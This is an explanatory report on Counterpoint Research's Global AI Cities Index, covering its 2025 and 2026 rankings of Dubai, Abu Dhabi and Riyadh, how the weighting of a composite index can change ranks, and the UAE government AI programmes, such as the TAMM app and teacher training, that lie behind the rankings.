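# Counterpoint's Global AI Cities Index and the Rankings of Dubai, Abu Dhabi and Riyadh

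## What is the Global AI Cities Index, and which edition ranked Dubai fourth and Riyadh 36th?

The Global AI Cities Index, compiled by the technology market research firm Counterpoint Research, ranks 100 large metropolitan areas by their development and use of artificial intelligence. The firm released the 2025 edition on 31 July 2025 and the 2026 edition in late November 2026. Singapore came first in both.

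Rankings attributed to the Global AI Cities Index circulated in October 2026, placing Dubai fourth in the world, Abu Dhabi eighth, and Riyadh, the Saudi capital, 36th. An accompanying explanation said Riyadh ranked lower because its use of AI lags behind Saudi Arabia's spending on infrastructure. The Dubai and Abu Dhabi ranks are from the 2025 edition. Riyadh's probably is too, but this is unconfirmed.

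Counterpoint offers market data, commentary and consulting, mostly to the technology industry. In the release that announced the 2025 edition, Counterpoint Research (2025) lists its clients as smartphone makers, chipmakers, "channel players" (distributors and shops) and Big Tech. Much of its coverage is hardware, including semiconductors, displays, cars and wearables, and AI is one of a dozen or so subjects. The firm's catalogue page, *Global AI Cities Index, 2025* (2025), lists the index as a report in its "AI 360" service.

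That client list slightly affects how to read the ranking. It includes no city governments, which have the most to gain from a high rank, but it does include the kind of company whose activity the index counts. Besides ranking cities, the 2025 edition tallies "AI City-influencing events" by technology supplier, with Microsoft the most active and Google and Amazon not far behind. This isn't evidence of bias, but the index is a commercial firm's judgement of where AI activity is happening, not an official statistic on who uses AI.

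### What kind of measurement it is

The index is a composite index, meaning a single score that combines several indicators under chosen weights. An indicator is one measured quantity, such as broadband speed or the number of start-ups. A weight is the share of the total that an indicator, or a group of them, decides. In the simplest version, the compiler puts every indicator on a common scale, multiplies each by its weight and adds up the results:

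score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here each x is a city's result on one indicator, each w is a weight, and the weights sum to 1.

The weights in a composite index can decide the order of the cities. For example, suppose an invented City A scores 90 out of 100 for AI infrastructure and 40 for AI use, while an invented City B scores 50 and 70. With equal weights, City A leads by 65 to 60. If infrastructure counts for 30 percent and use for 70 percent, City B leads by 64 to 55. A city's rank therefore depends partly on what the compiler thought important.

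The explanation for Riyadh's rank contrasts the same two quantities as that example, AI adoption and AI infrastructure. AI adoption is the use of AI by residents, firms or public bodies. AI infrastructure is the data centres, chips, power and networks that AI runs on. A country can have plenty of one and little of the other, because a data centre can serve users on another continent.

The units differ too. The headline figure in Arab News' *Saudi AI tool adoption more than doubles to 45.2%* (2026) measures adoption. It comes from the Saudi communications regulator and is the share of the country's internet users who used AI tools in 2025. The share was 55.7 percent among people aged 20 to 29 and 14.8 percent among those aged 60 to 74. For infrastructure, Fast Company Middle East gives data centre capacity in megawatts, the electrical power that the sites can supply to their machines. Capacity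 was 68 megawatts in 2021, 440 in 2025 and 467 in the first quarter of 2026. Percentages of people and megawatts can't be compared directly, so a claim that one lags behind the other needs another yardstick, such as a comparison with other countries. Both sets of figures cover Saudi Arabia as a whole, not Riyadh.

In *Why Gulf cities are strongly positioned to scale*, a post for the consultancy Oxford Economics, Majed (2026) says the leading Gulf cities score well on early adoption, and treats how well placed they are to build data centres, talent and research as a separate question.

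Counterpoint is inconsistent about what the index measures. Its 2025 release introduces the index as a study of AI adoption, but the note under the results chart says the scores measure AI development in each city. Press coverage uses both terms. *Dubai outstrips San Francisco for AI adoption and usage, report finds*, by Combs in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, refers to adoption. *Абу-Даби поднялся на третье место в рейтинге городов мира по развитию ИИ* (2026), by the Russian business news agency Prime (ПРАЙМ), refers to development in its coverage of the 2026 edition.

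"Development" looks like the better description. For the 2025 edition Counterpoint lists these ingredients:

- more than 5,000 AI initiatives, which are recorded public or private projects, programmes or investments involving AI
- the strength of communications infrastructure
- data centre and supercomputing initiatives
- university output
- the strength of the start-up scene

The list ends with "among other factors", so it may be incomplete, but none of the listed factors is a direct count of the people or firms that use AI. Some of the initiatives surely put AI into use, for example in a hospital or a traffic system, but others are plans, training schemes or buildings. A low rank could come from low adoption, or equally from having few start-ups or a weak university sector.

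### The 2025 edition

Counterpoint describes its sample as the 100 largest metropolitan areas in the world. Combs describes it as "100 of the world's largest", which is probably more accurate, since a strict ranking by population would be unlikely to include Abu Dhabi.

The top eight, in order, were Singapore, Seoul, Beijing, Dubai, San Francisco, Hong Kong, Tokyo and Abu Dhabi. No Middle Eastern country other than the UAE had a city in the top ten, so Riyadh ranked 11th or lower.

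Counterpoint mostly cited government programmes to explain the top cities' rankings. It credited Singapore's place to official bodies such as AI Singapore, a national programme, and to cooperation between public and private organisations in healthcare, transport and telecommunications. In Seoul, the city government had brought AI into healthcare and education, while the companies SK Telecom and Naver built new services. Beijing had announced formal AI lessons for all primary and secondary pupils, starting in 2025. Marc Einstein, the Counterpoint research director who spoke for the study, considered Dubai's place above San Francisco one of its surprises.

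Counterpoint also compared regions and fields, and these results can look quite different from the overall ranks. It put North America ahead of every other region "by a decent margin", although San Francisco was the only North American city in the top eight. Europe showed about half of North America's activity, which Einstein attributed to tougher regulation. Dallas led in supercomputing because of an Nvidia supercomputer plant, and Shenzhen led in robotics, ahead of Boston. None of those three cities made the overall top eight.

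The release also named Bengaluru, Riyadh, Hangzhou and São Paulo as among the fastest-growing AI cities in the world, but gave no growth figures. It said that Riyadh is the seat of a $100 billion Saudi AI investment initiative and that the operator STC had used AI to automate 5G traffic there during the Riyadh Season festival. The release included a chart of the top 15 cities, but its text did not give Riyadh's rank.

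### The 2026 edition

News of the 2026 edition first appeared on 24 November 2026. Counterpoint again assessed 100 cities. DoNews' *新加坡蝉联全球AI城市指数榜首，阿布扎比跻身前三* (2026), a short item on a Chinese technology site, reports that the firm used ten indicators and analysed more than 6,000 initiatives. An AI model wrote that item, so the number of initiatives deserves some caution. The number of indicators has better support, because Technical Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi ranks third in AI Cities Index*, dated 25 November, also gives ten categories and a total out of 100.

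*AI Cities Index 2026* (Kanchwala, 2026), an article in India's Free Press Journal, gives the scores of the top ten cities. The last column of the table adds each city's 2025 rank, as far as the published top eight shows it.

| 2026 rank | City | 2026 score (out of 100) | 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Singapore | 65.9 | 1 |
| 2 | Seoul | 64.9 | 2 |
| 3 | Abu Dhabi | 64.5 | 8 |
| 4 | Dubai | 62.4 | 4 |
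| 5 | San Francisco | 57.0 | 5 |
| 6 | London | 52.6 | below 8 |
| 7 | Beijing | 51.4 | 3 |
| 8 | Shanghai | 46.6 | below 8 |
| 9 | Shenzhen | 46.5 | below 8 |
| 10 | Hong Kong | 43.1 | 6 |

Abu Dhabi climbed five places to take Beijing's former spot in the top five, and the other four cities kept their places. Beijing slipped to seventh and Hong Kong to tenth, but Chinese cities did well as a group, with Shanghai and Shenzhen joining them in the top ten. Tokyo, seventh in 2025, dropped out of the top ten. According to DoNews, London was the only European city in the top 15.

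In explaining Singapore's lead, Counterpoint stressed government programmes in 2025. In 2026, according to Kanchwala, it found that private initiatives had overtaken public ones, with healthcare a major driver and foreign companies setting up laboratories and regional headquarters. Kanchwala's article dates the earlier, government-led picture to a "2024 study". That probably means the evidence behind the 2025 edition rather than a separate, older ranking, because DoNews says Singapore has led for two years running. ПРАЙМ reports that Counterpoint blames American cities' lag mainly on how little their local authorities do to develop AI.

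Bengaluru made the sharpest move on record outside the top ten. It ranked 26th in the 2025 edition, first among Indian cities, according to *Bengaluru Ranks 26th In Global AI City Index, Singapore Secures Top Spot* (2025), a news agency report in the Free Press Journal. In 2026 it entered the top 15, a rise of at least eleven places in about sixteen months.

Ranks can be compared across the two editions, but scores cannot. *Singapore Named World's Best AI City 2025* (Ridwan, 2025) gives Singapore's 2025 score as 84 out of 100, and its 2026 score was 65.9. A change in how Counterpoint scores cities is a much more likely cause than the top-ranked city losing a fifth of its AI development while its private sector was expanding. The 2026 edition added at least one new category, for city apps that run on AI.

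### Dating the October 2026 figures

The 2025 edition ranked Dubai fourth and Riyadh 36th. Dubai came fourth in both the 2025 and 2026 editions, but Abu Dhabi's rank distinguishes them. Combs places Abu Dhabi eighth in 2025, and Technical Review Middle East reports that it rose from eighth in 2025 to third in 2026. The timing also fits, because an article from October 2026 had only the 2025 edition to draw on unless Counterpoint briefed someone early, and an early briefing would have put Abu Dhabi third.

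The October 2026 reports therefore seem to have repeated results that were already fourteen or fifteen months old. This was not exactly an error, since no newer edition existed. Other outlets had done the same. In February, for example, The National (2026) cited Dubai's place above San Francisco and dated the study only loosely. But readers could be misled if they took the October articles to describe the cities' standing that month. Within about eight weeks at most, the Abu Dhabi figure was out of date by five places.

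The edition that ranked Riyadh 36th is harder to identify. Searches in English and Arabic turn up no October 2026 report that gives the rank, so there is no article to check for the edition it cites. The circumstantial evidence favours 2025. The figure circulated with two ranks that certainly come from that edition. It also fits what Counterpoint published at the time, which left Riyadh outside the top ten but among the fast growers. Bengaluru had the same "fastest-growing" label and ranked 26th, so a city with that label could still be well down the list. Bengaluru's rank was made public by an Indian news agency, not in the text of Counterpoint's global release, and Riyadh's could easily have come out the same way, through the regional press.

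There is some chance that the number came from another ranking, because similar studies appeared within weeks of one another. In September 2026 the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (البيان) covered an "AI cities index" by The Observer, a different publisher, in *أبوظبي ودبي بين أفضل 15 مدينة عالمياً في تبني الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). The headline puts Abu Dhabi and Dubai among the top 15, which would be odd wording if both had made the top ten. allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), published on 15 October, covers the Intelligent Cities Index of Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, and lists Dubai second among the leaders, after London. Neither study looks like a match for "Dubai fourth, Abu Dhabi eighth", but a writer who drew on several rankings could have mixed them.

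If Riyadh did rank 36th in 2025, it was well behind its Gulf neighbours, 32 places below Dubai and 28 below Abu Dhabi. It would still have ranked above 64 of the 100 cities in the sample, which is a fairly good result for a large city.

Riyadh's rank in the 2026 edition is unknown, as searches found no figure for it. Coverage of that edition lists the top ten, which does not include Riyadh, and places Bengaluru between 11th and 15th. Cities moved so far between the editions that 36th is not a safe guess for 2026. A rise as large as Bengaluru's would take Riyadh to 25th or better.

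## How does Counterpoint turn AI activity into a score, and how firm are the ranks?

Counterpoint builds the index in roughly five steps. It chooses 100 cities, collects AI initiatives for each, scores the cities on a set of indicators, groups the indicators and combines the results into a total out of 100. The firm has described these steps only in outline, so outsiders can't recompute a rank, but they can estimate which ranks would stay the same if the method changed slightly.

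### From initiatives to a total out of 100

The initiatives behind the 2025 edition average about 50 per city. Counterpoint also looked at AI projects in twenty industries. ICTbusiness' *Top AI Cities Focus on Healthcare, Education, and City Management*, a trade news item, reports 290 initiatives in education and 238 in city management. Healthcare had more than either, and 34 percent of its initiatives were smart hospitals and clinics. The most common education initiatives put AI into the school curriculum (29 percent), and the most common in city management were for traffic control (22 percent).

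The 100 cities average only 2.9 education initiatives and 2.4 city management initiatives each, so a handful of overlooked projects could change which city leads. Chatbots that help residents use government services made up 12 percent of the city management total, or about 29 initiatives. That seems low for 100 large cities in 2025, so the record probably includes only initiatives that Counterpoint's analysts came across.

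Much of the record also seems to fall outside the twenty industries. City management ranked third, so none of the 17 industries below it could have had more than 238 initiatives. If those 17 averaged half that number, they had about 2,000 in total, and education and city management add 528. Healthcare would then need about 2,450 to bring the total to 5,000, more than eight times the figure for education. More likely, data centres, research funding, training schemes and start-up programmes make up the difference.

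Counterpoint Research doesn't say what it measured for any of the other factors in the 2025 edition. University output, for example, might mean research papers, patents or graduates, and a city can be strong in one and weak in another.

More of the structure is public for 2026. Of the ten indicators, Technical Review Middle East names five: public sector initiatives, private sector initiatives, AI governance, mobile broadband and AI city apps. DoNews adds physical AI, the industry's term for robots, self-driving vehicles and other machines that act in the world. The remaining four are unknown. Kanchwala lists three broader groups, into which the ten presumably fall:

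- government and city initiatives
- business and investment
- infrastructure and research

Mobile broadband must belong to infrastructure, but physical AI could go in any of the three.

The figures of ten indicators and 6,000 initiatives come from press coverage, which probably took them from a Counterpoint statement that ПРАЙМ quoted on 24 November. An AI-written DoNews item and *Asia domina el desarrollo de la IA* (2026), an article by the Chilean broadcaster 24 Horas, both give more than 6,000 initiatives. The 24 Horas article wasn't written carefully, though, as it links the name of Counterpoint's index to The Observer's separate ranking.

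Counterpoint marked city apps out of five, and gave the only 5.00 to TAMM, Abu Dhabi's government services app. It hasn't published the weights for either edition, so we can't tell how much the app mark adds to the total of 100. There could be ten equally weighted indicators, each marked from zero to five, with every mark worth two points. But the app indicator could just as well be worth five points, with other indicators worth more.

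Counterpoint hasn't published the list of initiatives or the full set of indicator scores either. Paying clients may have them. Counterpoint reserves its research for clients and forbids them to share it without written consent, according to a notice at the end of *2025 年世界 AI 都市指数* (2025), the Japanese version of the 2025 release. A client who knew the weights would therefore need permission to publish them.

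### What a sound index should disclose

The usual reference for this kind of work is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD, a grouping of mostly rich countries, and the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The *Handbook* divides the job into ten steps. It advises compilers to start by defining what they want to measure, then justify their choice of data, explain how they filled gaps and put different measures on a common scale, and state the weights. It also advises them to test how far the results change when those choices change. The *Handbook* treats all weights as value judgements, including those produced by a statistical procedure.

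Measured against that list, Counterpoint's public material has large gaps.

| What a reader needs | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for choosing cities | "Largest" 100, measure not given | Not public |
| Rule for what counts as one initiative | Not public | Not public |
| Indicators | Partial list of ingredients | Six of ten |
| Groups | Not public | Three |
| Weights | Not public | Not public |
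| Treatment of missing data | Not public | Not public |
| Adjustment for population | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Tests with other weights or indicators | Not public | Not public |

A market research firm sells its method along with its results, so some secrecy is normal. Counterpoint also has no agreed standard to follow. Oxford Insights, the consultancy behind the Government AI Readiness Index, found in *Cities Integrating AI Into Public Services With No Common Framework* (2026) that cities lack a shared way of assessing how ready they are for AI. The finding is plausible, though Oxford Insights has an interest in it because it proposed its own index in the same announcement. Without a shared framework, each index compiler decides what an "AI city" is.

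### The choice of cities and the question of size

Counterpoint Research describes its 100 metropolitan areas as the largest in the world but doesn't say by what measure. If the measure is population, it's doubtful that Dubai and Abu Dhabi qualify. In *The World's Cities in 2018*, the United Nations counted 81 cities with more than 5 million people and projected 109 by 2030, so a place in the top 100 in the mid-2020s should take about 5 million. Dubai had about 4 million residents in 2025. Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform has 4.9 million users, which would be slightly too few even if taken as the city's population, and that figure covers the whole emirate, including the inland city of Al Ain.

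San Francisco is also a borderline case, because the result depends on where its metropolitan area ends. If the area includes San Jose and the rest of Silicon Valley, the city easily qualifies and also has the headquarters of Google and Nvidia. Counterpoint hasn't published the boundaries it uses.

Dubai and Abu Dhabi would qualify more easily if Counterpoint ranked city size by economic output than by population. Counterpoint may instead have picked large cities with notable AI activity, which would fit the looser description in Combs (2025) of a study of cities' "affinity and readiness for AI". The choice of sample matters most for the lower ranks. Riyadh has more than 7 million people and belongs in the sample by any measure. But if Counterpoint replaced some huge cities that have little AI activity with smaller ones that have a lot, Riyadh reached 36th against stronger competition than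 "the largest 100" implies.

Size could also affect the scores. Suppose a city of 4 million people has 60 initiatives and a city of 20 million has 100. The larger city has the higher count, but the smaller one has 15 initiatives per million people, compared with 5 in the larger one. The OECD and the Joint Research Centre advise index compilers to scale such quantities by population or another measure of size, to compare large and small places fairly. Nothing public suggests that Counterpoint does this.

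This doesn't necessarily hurt small cities. Three of the six known indicators for 2026 (governance, mobile broadband and the city app) hardly depend on population. For example, a city needs only one good app, however many people live there. The two indicators for public and private initiatives presumably favour big cities. The balance between these two groups depends on the indicators' weights, which Counterpoint hasn't published.

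### Announcements, publicity and use

Counterpoint ranked Dallas above Beijing in supercomputing in 2025 because of an Nvidia plant, a clear case of the index placing a planned project above working machines. Nvidia announced its Texas plants in April 2025 and expected to reach mass production 12 to 15 months later. The plant had not reached mass production when Counterpoint released the ranking at the end of July. It is also a factory that makes machines for customers elsewhere, so it gives firms in Dallas no computing power of their own.

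Fang Yu, a researcher at the China Academy of Urban Planning and Design, describes the same problem with data centres in *全球大模型都出自哪些城市？京杭占三成* (2026), an article by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, had signed 89 data centre projects by the middle of 2026. Fang would judge the lasting benefit to such a city by who uses the computing power, whether they place long-term orders and whether local firms build services around those orders. Fang considers these better measures than the number of signed projects, which is closer to what an index measures when it counts initiatives.

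Counterpoint seems to be moving towards measuring use in parts of the index. The new app indicator gives credit for apps that let residents complete a transaction from start to finish, regardless of how many apps a city has. According to 24 Horas, the 2026 index also covers how well cities integrate AI into everyday services. But an analyst's score for the quality of a service doesn't measure how many people use it.

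Cities that publicise their projects probably score higher than equally active cities that don't. Counterpoint's Japanese release lists offices in Hong Kong, the US, South Korea, India, the UK, Argentina, China, Taiwan and Japan, but none in the Middle East or Africa. An analyst in Seoul can hear about an unpublicised hospital project from the people who run it. The firm is more likely to depend on government and company announcements for Riyadh or Dubai. This is a guess, because Counterpoint hasn't described its sources.

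But a long list of initiatives isn't enough for a high rank. In 2025 Madrid came third in both healthcare and education, the two busiest industries, yet finished outside the overall top eight. Bengaluru led the world in city management but came 26th overall. Dubai came fourth overall, though ICTbusiness doesn't name it among the top three in any of the three busiest industries. Other industries, or indicators that don't count projects, must have raised its score.

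Government activity appears to weigh heavily in the score, since Counterpoint mainly blames local authorities for the lag of American cities. Producing AI models seems to matter less. According to Yicai, the research group Epoch AI recorded 169 notable AI models worldwide between January 2025 and September 2026, and 74 of them came from the San Francisco Bay Area. San Francisco still finished 8.9 points behind Singapore. The emphasis on government helps cities whose rulers control many services, and it may also help capitals if they get credit for national programmes. For Riyadh, that could include the $100 billion Saudi investment initiative, although much of the money could go elsewhere in the country.

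Counterpoint tallies the activity of technology companies such as Microsoft, Nvidia and Huawei, which belong to the market it serves. It hasn't said whether any of them is a client, but its analysts deal with "analyst relations" staff, whose job is to keep research firms informed about their employer. Counterpoint will therefore hear about a new Microsoft data centre more easily than about a system a hospital built for itself. That could tilt the index towards cities where global companies invest, but it's hard to see how it would favour Dubai over Riyadh.

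### How the weights can reverse an order

This example uses two invented cities and the three groups of the 2026 edition. City A has a very active government but is otherwise average, while City B is fairly good at everything.

| | Government and city initiatives | Business and investment | Infrastructure and research | Total, equal weights | Total, weights of 50, 25 and 25 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
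| City A | 90 | 50 | 50 | 63.3 | 70 |
| City B | 60 | 65 | 70 | 65 | 63.75 |

With equal weights, City B wins by 1.7 points. If government initiatives count for half of the total, City A wins by more than six points, even though neither city has changed.

It takes much less than that to reverse the order. Let w be the weight of government initiatives, and split the rest equally between the other two groups. The totals are then:

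City A = 90w + 50(1 − w) = 50 + 40w

City B = 60w + 67.5(1 − w) = 67.5 − 7.5w

The two cities tie when 47.5w = 17.5, so w is about 0.37. Equal weighting sets w at 0.33, but a compiler could just as reasonably treat government as slightly more important than the other groups and give it 38 percent, which would put City A first.

The scores also depend on how Counterpoint combines the groups, and it hasn't said whether it uses a weighted sum or a geometric mean. In a weighted sum, a high score in one group makes up for a low score in another. Some compilers instead use a geometric mean, which for three equally weighted groups is the cube root of the product of their scores. This penalises uneven results, so City A would fall from 63.3 to 60.8, while City B would stay at about 65. Marc Einstein, Counterpoint's research director, said of the 2026 results that cities moved ahead where government,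 industry and infrastructure developed together. If the firm thinks a good AI city is a balanced one, a geometric mean would reflect that better than a weighted sum.

### How close the real scores are

In the 2026 edition, only 1.4 points separate Singapore in first place from Abu Dhabi in third. Under the simple scheme of ten equal indicators marked out of five, that is 0.7 of a mark on a single indicator, so an analyst could close the gap by rating Singapore's governance 4.3 instead of 5. Shanghai's 0.1-point lead over Shenzhen is effectively a tie, because scores are rounded to one decimal place and the unrounded gap could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.2.

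Dubai, in fourth place, has a firmer lead over San Francisco than Abu Dhabi has over Dubai. Dubai is 5.4 points ahead of San Francisco, the widest gap between consecutive ranks in the top ten, and 2.1 behind Abu Dhabi. Under the same scheme, San Francisco would need another 2.7 marks on one indicator to catch up, or about a quarter of a mark on each of the ten. Marking errors are unlikely to close that gap, but a change of weights might, because in the invented example it moved the gap between the cities by almost eight points.

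Another test, which the OECD and the Joint Research Centre recommend, is to leave out one indicator and see whether the ranks change. The app indicator is a good candidate because Counterpoint used TAMM as its benchmark for the top mark, which guaranteed Abu Dhabi full marks. The ten indicators have equal weight, so that perfect 5.00 supplied 10 of Abu Dhabi's 64.5 points, and the other nine indicators supplied 54.5. Dubai's total was 62.4, so without the app indicator it would overtake Abu Dhabi if its app had scored below 3.95, which is worth 7.9 points. San Francisco would overtake Abu Dhabi only if its app had scored below 1.25. London, with a total of 52.6, would stay behind Abu Dhabi even if its app had scored zero.

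So the order within the top four could easily change, but their lead over most other cities looks real, at least by Counterpoint's definition of an AI city.

Ranks further down are less firm. Hong Kong came tenth in 2026 with 43.1 points, and 90 cities rank below it. Even if the last city scored zero, the average gap between neighbours from tenth place to hundredth would be less than half a point, so gaining or losing two points would move a typical city by four places or more. Top scores were higher in 2025, when Singapore had a reported 84, so the average gap across the whole table could be up to 0.85 points. If Riyadh's 36th place comes from that edition, it's best read as somewhere in the thirties or a little outside them, and it wouldn't support a claim that Riyadh is behind the city in 33rd place.

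### Comparing one edition with another

The new app indicator can't by itself explain Singapore's fall from the 84 that Ridwan reports for 2025 to 65.9. If the indicator made up a tenth of the total score and Singapore got zero on it, 84 would become 75.6. A second new indicator with the same weight and another zero would lower the score to 67.2, still above 65.9. Counterpoint must have made a larger change, perhaps by replacing several indicators, changing the weights or scoring more strictly.

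A change of scale is another possibility, and it can lower a city's score even as the city improves. Many compilers give the best city on an indicator 100 and score the others in proportion. Suppose a city has broadband at 300 megabits per second and the leader has 400, so the city scores 75. If the city reaches 360 a year later and the leader reaches 600, the city's score drops to 60. Counterpoint's use of one city's app as the benchmark for full marks is similar, because the standard rises whenever the best example improves.

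A change of scale that affects every city alike leaves the ranks unchanged, but new indicators or weights can alter them. A city that rose between 2025 and 2026 may have done more with AI, its rivals may have done less, or the new rules may suit it better. Abu Dhabi climbed in the edition that introduced an indicator on which it set the standard. Under the equal-weights scheme, it would still have finished ahead of London without that indicator, so the new rule probably accounts for only part of the climb. Bengaluru went from 26th to 15th, and 24 Horas puts Tokyo, seventh in 2025, in 11th place. Tokyo's drop is unlikely to mean that it has less AI than it did a year earlier.

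Counterpoint could make the two years comparable by scoring the 2025 evidence under the 2026 rules. The United Nations Development Programme does this for its Human Development Index. It recalculates earlier years with its current data and method, and tells readers to use those figures for comparisons over time. Abu Dhabi did rise five places between Counterpoint's two published tables, but without such a recalculation, the rise is only weak evidence of how much AI in the city changed.

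## Why do Dubai and Abu Dhabi rank so high?

Dubai and Abu Dhabi rank high mainly because their governments run many AI programmes, and Counterpoint gives a lot of credit for these. Some have reached many people, while others are still targets. Separate studies suggest that people in the UAE use AI more than people in almost any other country.

Dubai and Abu Dhabi are each the capital of one of the seven emirates that make up the UAE. Each emirate has its own government, and a federal government runs national ministries, so some of the programmes below belong to one city and others cover the whole country.

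### Counterpoint's reasons for Dubai's rank

In Counterpoint Research's *Singapore named world's top AI city* (2025), Marc Einstein explained Dubai's 2025 rank. He said the city had an AI strategist in every government department, was giving all teachers AI training, and had a "One Prompter" programme to train one million AI engineers. He also pointed to massive state investment in every sector "from energy to media production".

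Dubai does have AI strategists, called Chief AI Officers. Dubai Protocol's *Hamdan bin Mohammed appoints 22 Chief AI Officers across government entities* (2024) lists the 22 bodies that received one in June 2024, including the police, the customs service, the health authority and the electricity and water utility. The officers' job is to lead AI plans in their own organisations. "Every government department" was an exaggeration, at least in 2024, because the list does not include the Knowledge and Human Development Authority, which oversees Dubai's private schools. The crown prince, Sheikh Hamdan, called the appointments an initial phase.

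More than 20 Chief AI Officers met Sheikh Hamdan in November 2025. Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed meets with Chief AI Officers of government entities* (2025) mentions leadership training and a study trip to the United States, but no results, such as faster or cheaper services. Dubai has filled the posts, but it's hard to tell what the officers have achieved.

Einstein's claim about teachers was stronger than the evidence for it. In June 2024, Dubai announced AI training for its teachers, with practical and online lessons, regular assessments and awards totalling 1 million dirhams (about $270,000) for the ten most innovative teachers. But Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed launches initiative to expand role of educators* doesn't give the number of teachers who would take part.

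The evidence of large-scale training dates from 2026. According to Middle East AI News' *UAE trains 25,000 teachers in AI in seven weeks* (2026), about 25,000 educators in 710 UAE schools, an average of about 35 per school, completed an AI literacy programme between 11 May and 30 June. Alef Education, an education technology company, ran the programme with Microsoft. The newspaper Aletihad (2026) names Dubai's school authority among the bodies that rolled it out.

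The education ministry followed with a training week in August for more than 24,000 school staff, although AI was only one of the subjects (Saseendran, 2026, *UAE Ministry of Education trains over 24,000 educators, school support staff*). On 2 September, the UAE Cabinet reviewed a programme that aims to train 22,000 teachers and educators in AI, according to the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm (2026). Abigael and Grassi (2026) say in *More AI and less screen time* that this training will cover teaching, assessment and lesson planning.

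These totals can't be added together because the same teacher could have attended both courses and also count towards the September target. That target is smaller than the number who had already finished the spring course, so it presumably refers to more advanced training. A separate programme for Dubai's private schools, with money from the port operator DP World, should reach about 3,600 teachers and 80,500 students. It will begin with pilots in selected schools, according to Dubai Media Office.

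Einstein's description of "One Prompter" was the least accurate. The programme is called One Million Prompters. Dubai Future Foundation's *One Million Prompters* describes four one-hour modules on the basics of AI, writing prompts (the instructions a user gives a chatbot), office work and creative work. A shop manager could learn something useful from these modules, but they don't train engineers to build AI systems.

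Dubai launched the programme in May 2024 and opened it to people worldwide in January 2025. Dubai Media Office's *DCAI opens global registrations* reports a target of training a million people in three years, or more than 900 a day. Searches found no published count of how many have finished. Even reaching the target wouldn't reveal much about Dubai, because learners abroad count equally towards the total.

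State investment is the hardest reason to check, because Counterpoint's release gives no amounts for Dubai. The release mentions one deal, between the chipmaker Nvidia and the Dubai telecoms operator du, and Combs says Nvidia's partnerships with du helped raise the city's rank.

Dubai's more recent projects include services that the public can use. In March 2026 Dubai Media Office announced driverless taxi services through Uber and the Chinese robotaxi operator Apollo Go, and in August it announced an AI system that issues building permits automatically. The taxis may have helped Dubai on the physical AI indicator in the 2026 edition, but both projects came too late to explain its rank in 2025.

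### What TAMM does with AI

TAMM, Abu Dhabi's government services app, gives residents access to more than 1,200 public and private services. The Department of Government Enablement (DGE) built it with more than 45 other organisations.

TAMM AutoGov, a feature launched in October 2025, handles routine tasks such as renewing licences, settling payments and booking medical appointments. DGE says it does so without users having to ask. On an ordinary government website, a driver has to notice that a licence is about to expire, find the form, fill it in and pay.

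According to Technical Review Middle East, an app could earn Counterpoint's top mark of 5.00 only if it completed whole transactions and used AI to adapt to each user and act before being asked. The score didn't measure how often AutoGov makes a mistake.

Abu Dhabi's own figures for TAMM are impressive, but they don't isolate the effect of AI:

- DGE says the app saves more than 36 million visits to government offices a year and that 90 percent of requests are resolved within a day. An online portal without AI would also save many of those visits.
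- User satisfaction rose from 78 percent in 2022, before TAMM had AI, to 94.5 percent in 2026. The app probably improved in other ways over those four years.
- The app's 4.9 million users outnumber the emirate's residents, of whom there were only a little over 4 million in 2024. The figure may therefore count accounts, including those of people who have left or who live in another emirate.

### How much of Abu Dhabi's rise could come from new indicators?

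Abu Dhabi also received the maximum score for AI governance and for mobile broadband in 2026. Assuming again that each of the ten indicators is worth ten points, its three perfect scores would account for 30 of the 64.5 points that placed it third. The other seven indicators would account for 34.5, slightly less than half of the points available.

Of those three indicators, only the app is certainly new. The 2025 edition already covered communications infrastructure, and it may or may not have scored governance. If both the app and governance were new, we can estimate their effect by removing them, which leaves Abu Dhabi with 44.5 points. Singapore and Seoul would stay ahead of it whatever they had scored on the two indicators. Other cities would overtake it only if they had gained little from them:

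| City | 2026 score | Would overtake Abu Dhabi if its app and governance points, out of 20, were |
|---|---|---|
| Dubai | 62.4 | below 17.9 |
| San Francisco | 57.0 | below 12.5 |
| London | 52.6 | below 8.1 |
| Beijing | 51.4 | below 6.9 |
| Hong Kong | 43.1 | could not overtake |

Dubai and San Francisco could easily fall below those limits, which would put Abu Dhabi fifth. London and Beijing would need quite poor marks on both indicators to fall below theirs. The two indicators could plausibly account for about two of the five places that Abu Dhabi gained. The other three would have to come from more AI activity, weaker results elsewhere or other changes to the method.

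Counterpoint credits Abu Dhabi with a broad range of activity, including education, finance, healthcare and data centres. It names the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the local AI companies G42 and Presight, and Microsoft. Einstein says in Kanchwala that Abu Dhabi and Dubai showed how targeted investment could bring rapid progress.

### AI agents in government and the 5-gigawatt campus

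Two of the UAE's largest AI plans are still at an early stage. In April 2026 the government set a target of delivering half of its services through AI agents within two years. AI agents carry out tasks in several steps, such as checking documents, taking a payment and issuing a permit. About a third of the time had passed by December 2026, and it's unclear how many services had moved to agents. AutoGov and Dubai's building permits are examples of such services, but AutoGov is older than the plan, and both belong to individual emirates.

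How the government counts services will matter a lot. Suppose it offers 1,000 services and the 100 most popular receive 90 percent of applications. It could meet the target by having agents handle 500 rarely used services, which would cover less than 10 percent of applications. If agents handled only the 100 popular ones, the government would miss the target but change far more of what residents experience.

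The other plan is a campus of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi. Combs, in *Singapore, Chile and UAE lead in AI adoption, study finds*, describes it as a joint project with the United States that will have 5 gigawatts of capacity. That is more than ten times Saudi Arabia's total data centre capacity in early 2026.

However, five gigawatts is the planned size of the whole site. OpenAI and its partners said in 2025 that the first 200 megawatts, 4 percent of the total, would open in 2026. It is unclear how much is running now. As with the Dallas plant, Counterpoint could give Abu Dhabi credit for the campus years before most of it exists. Even a finished campus would be poor evidence of AI use in the city, since many of its customers will probably be abroad.

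### How much people in the UAE use AI

The available studies of AI use cover the whole UAE, but they are still a reasonable guide to the two cities because roughly seven in ten of the country's residents live in the emirates of Dubai and Abu Dhabi.

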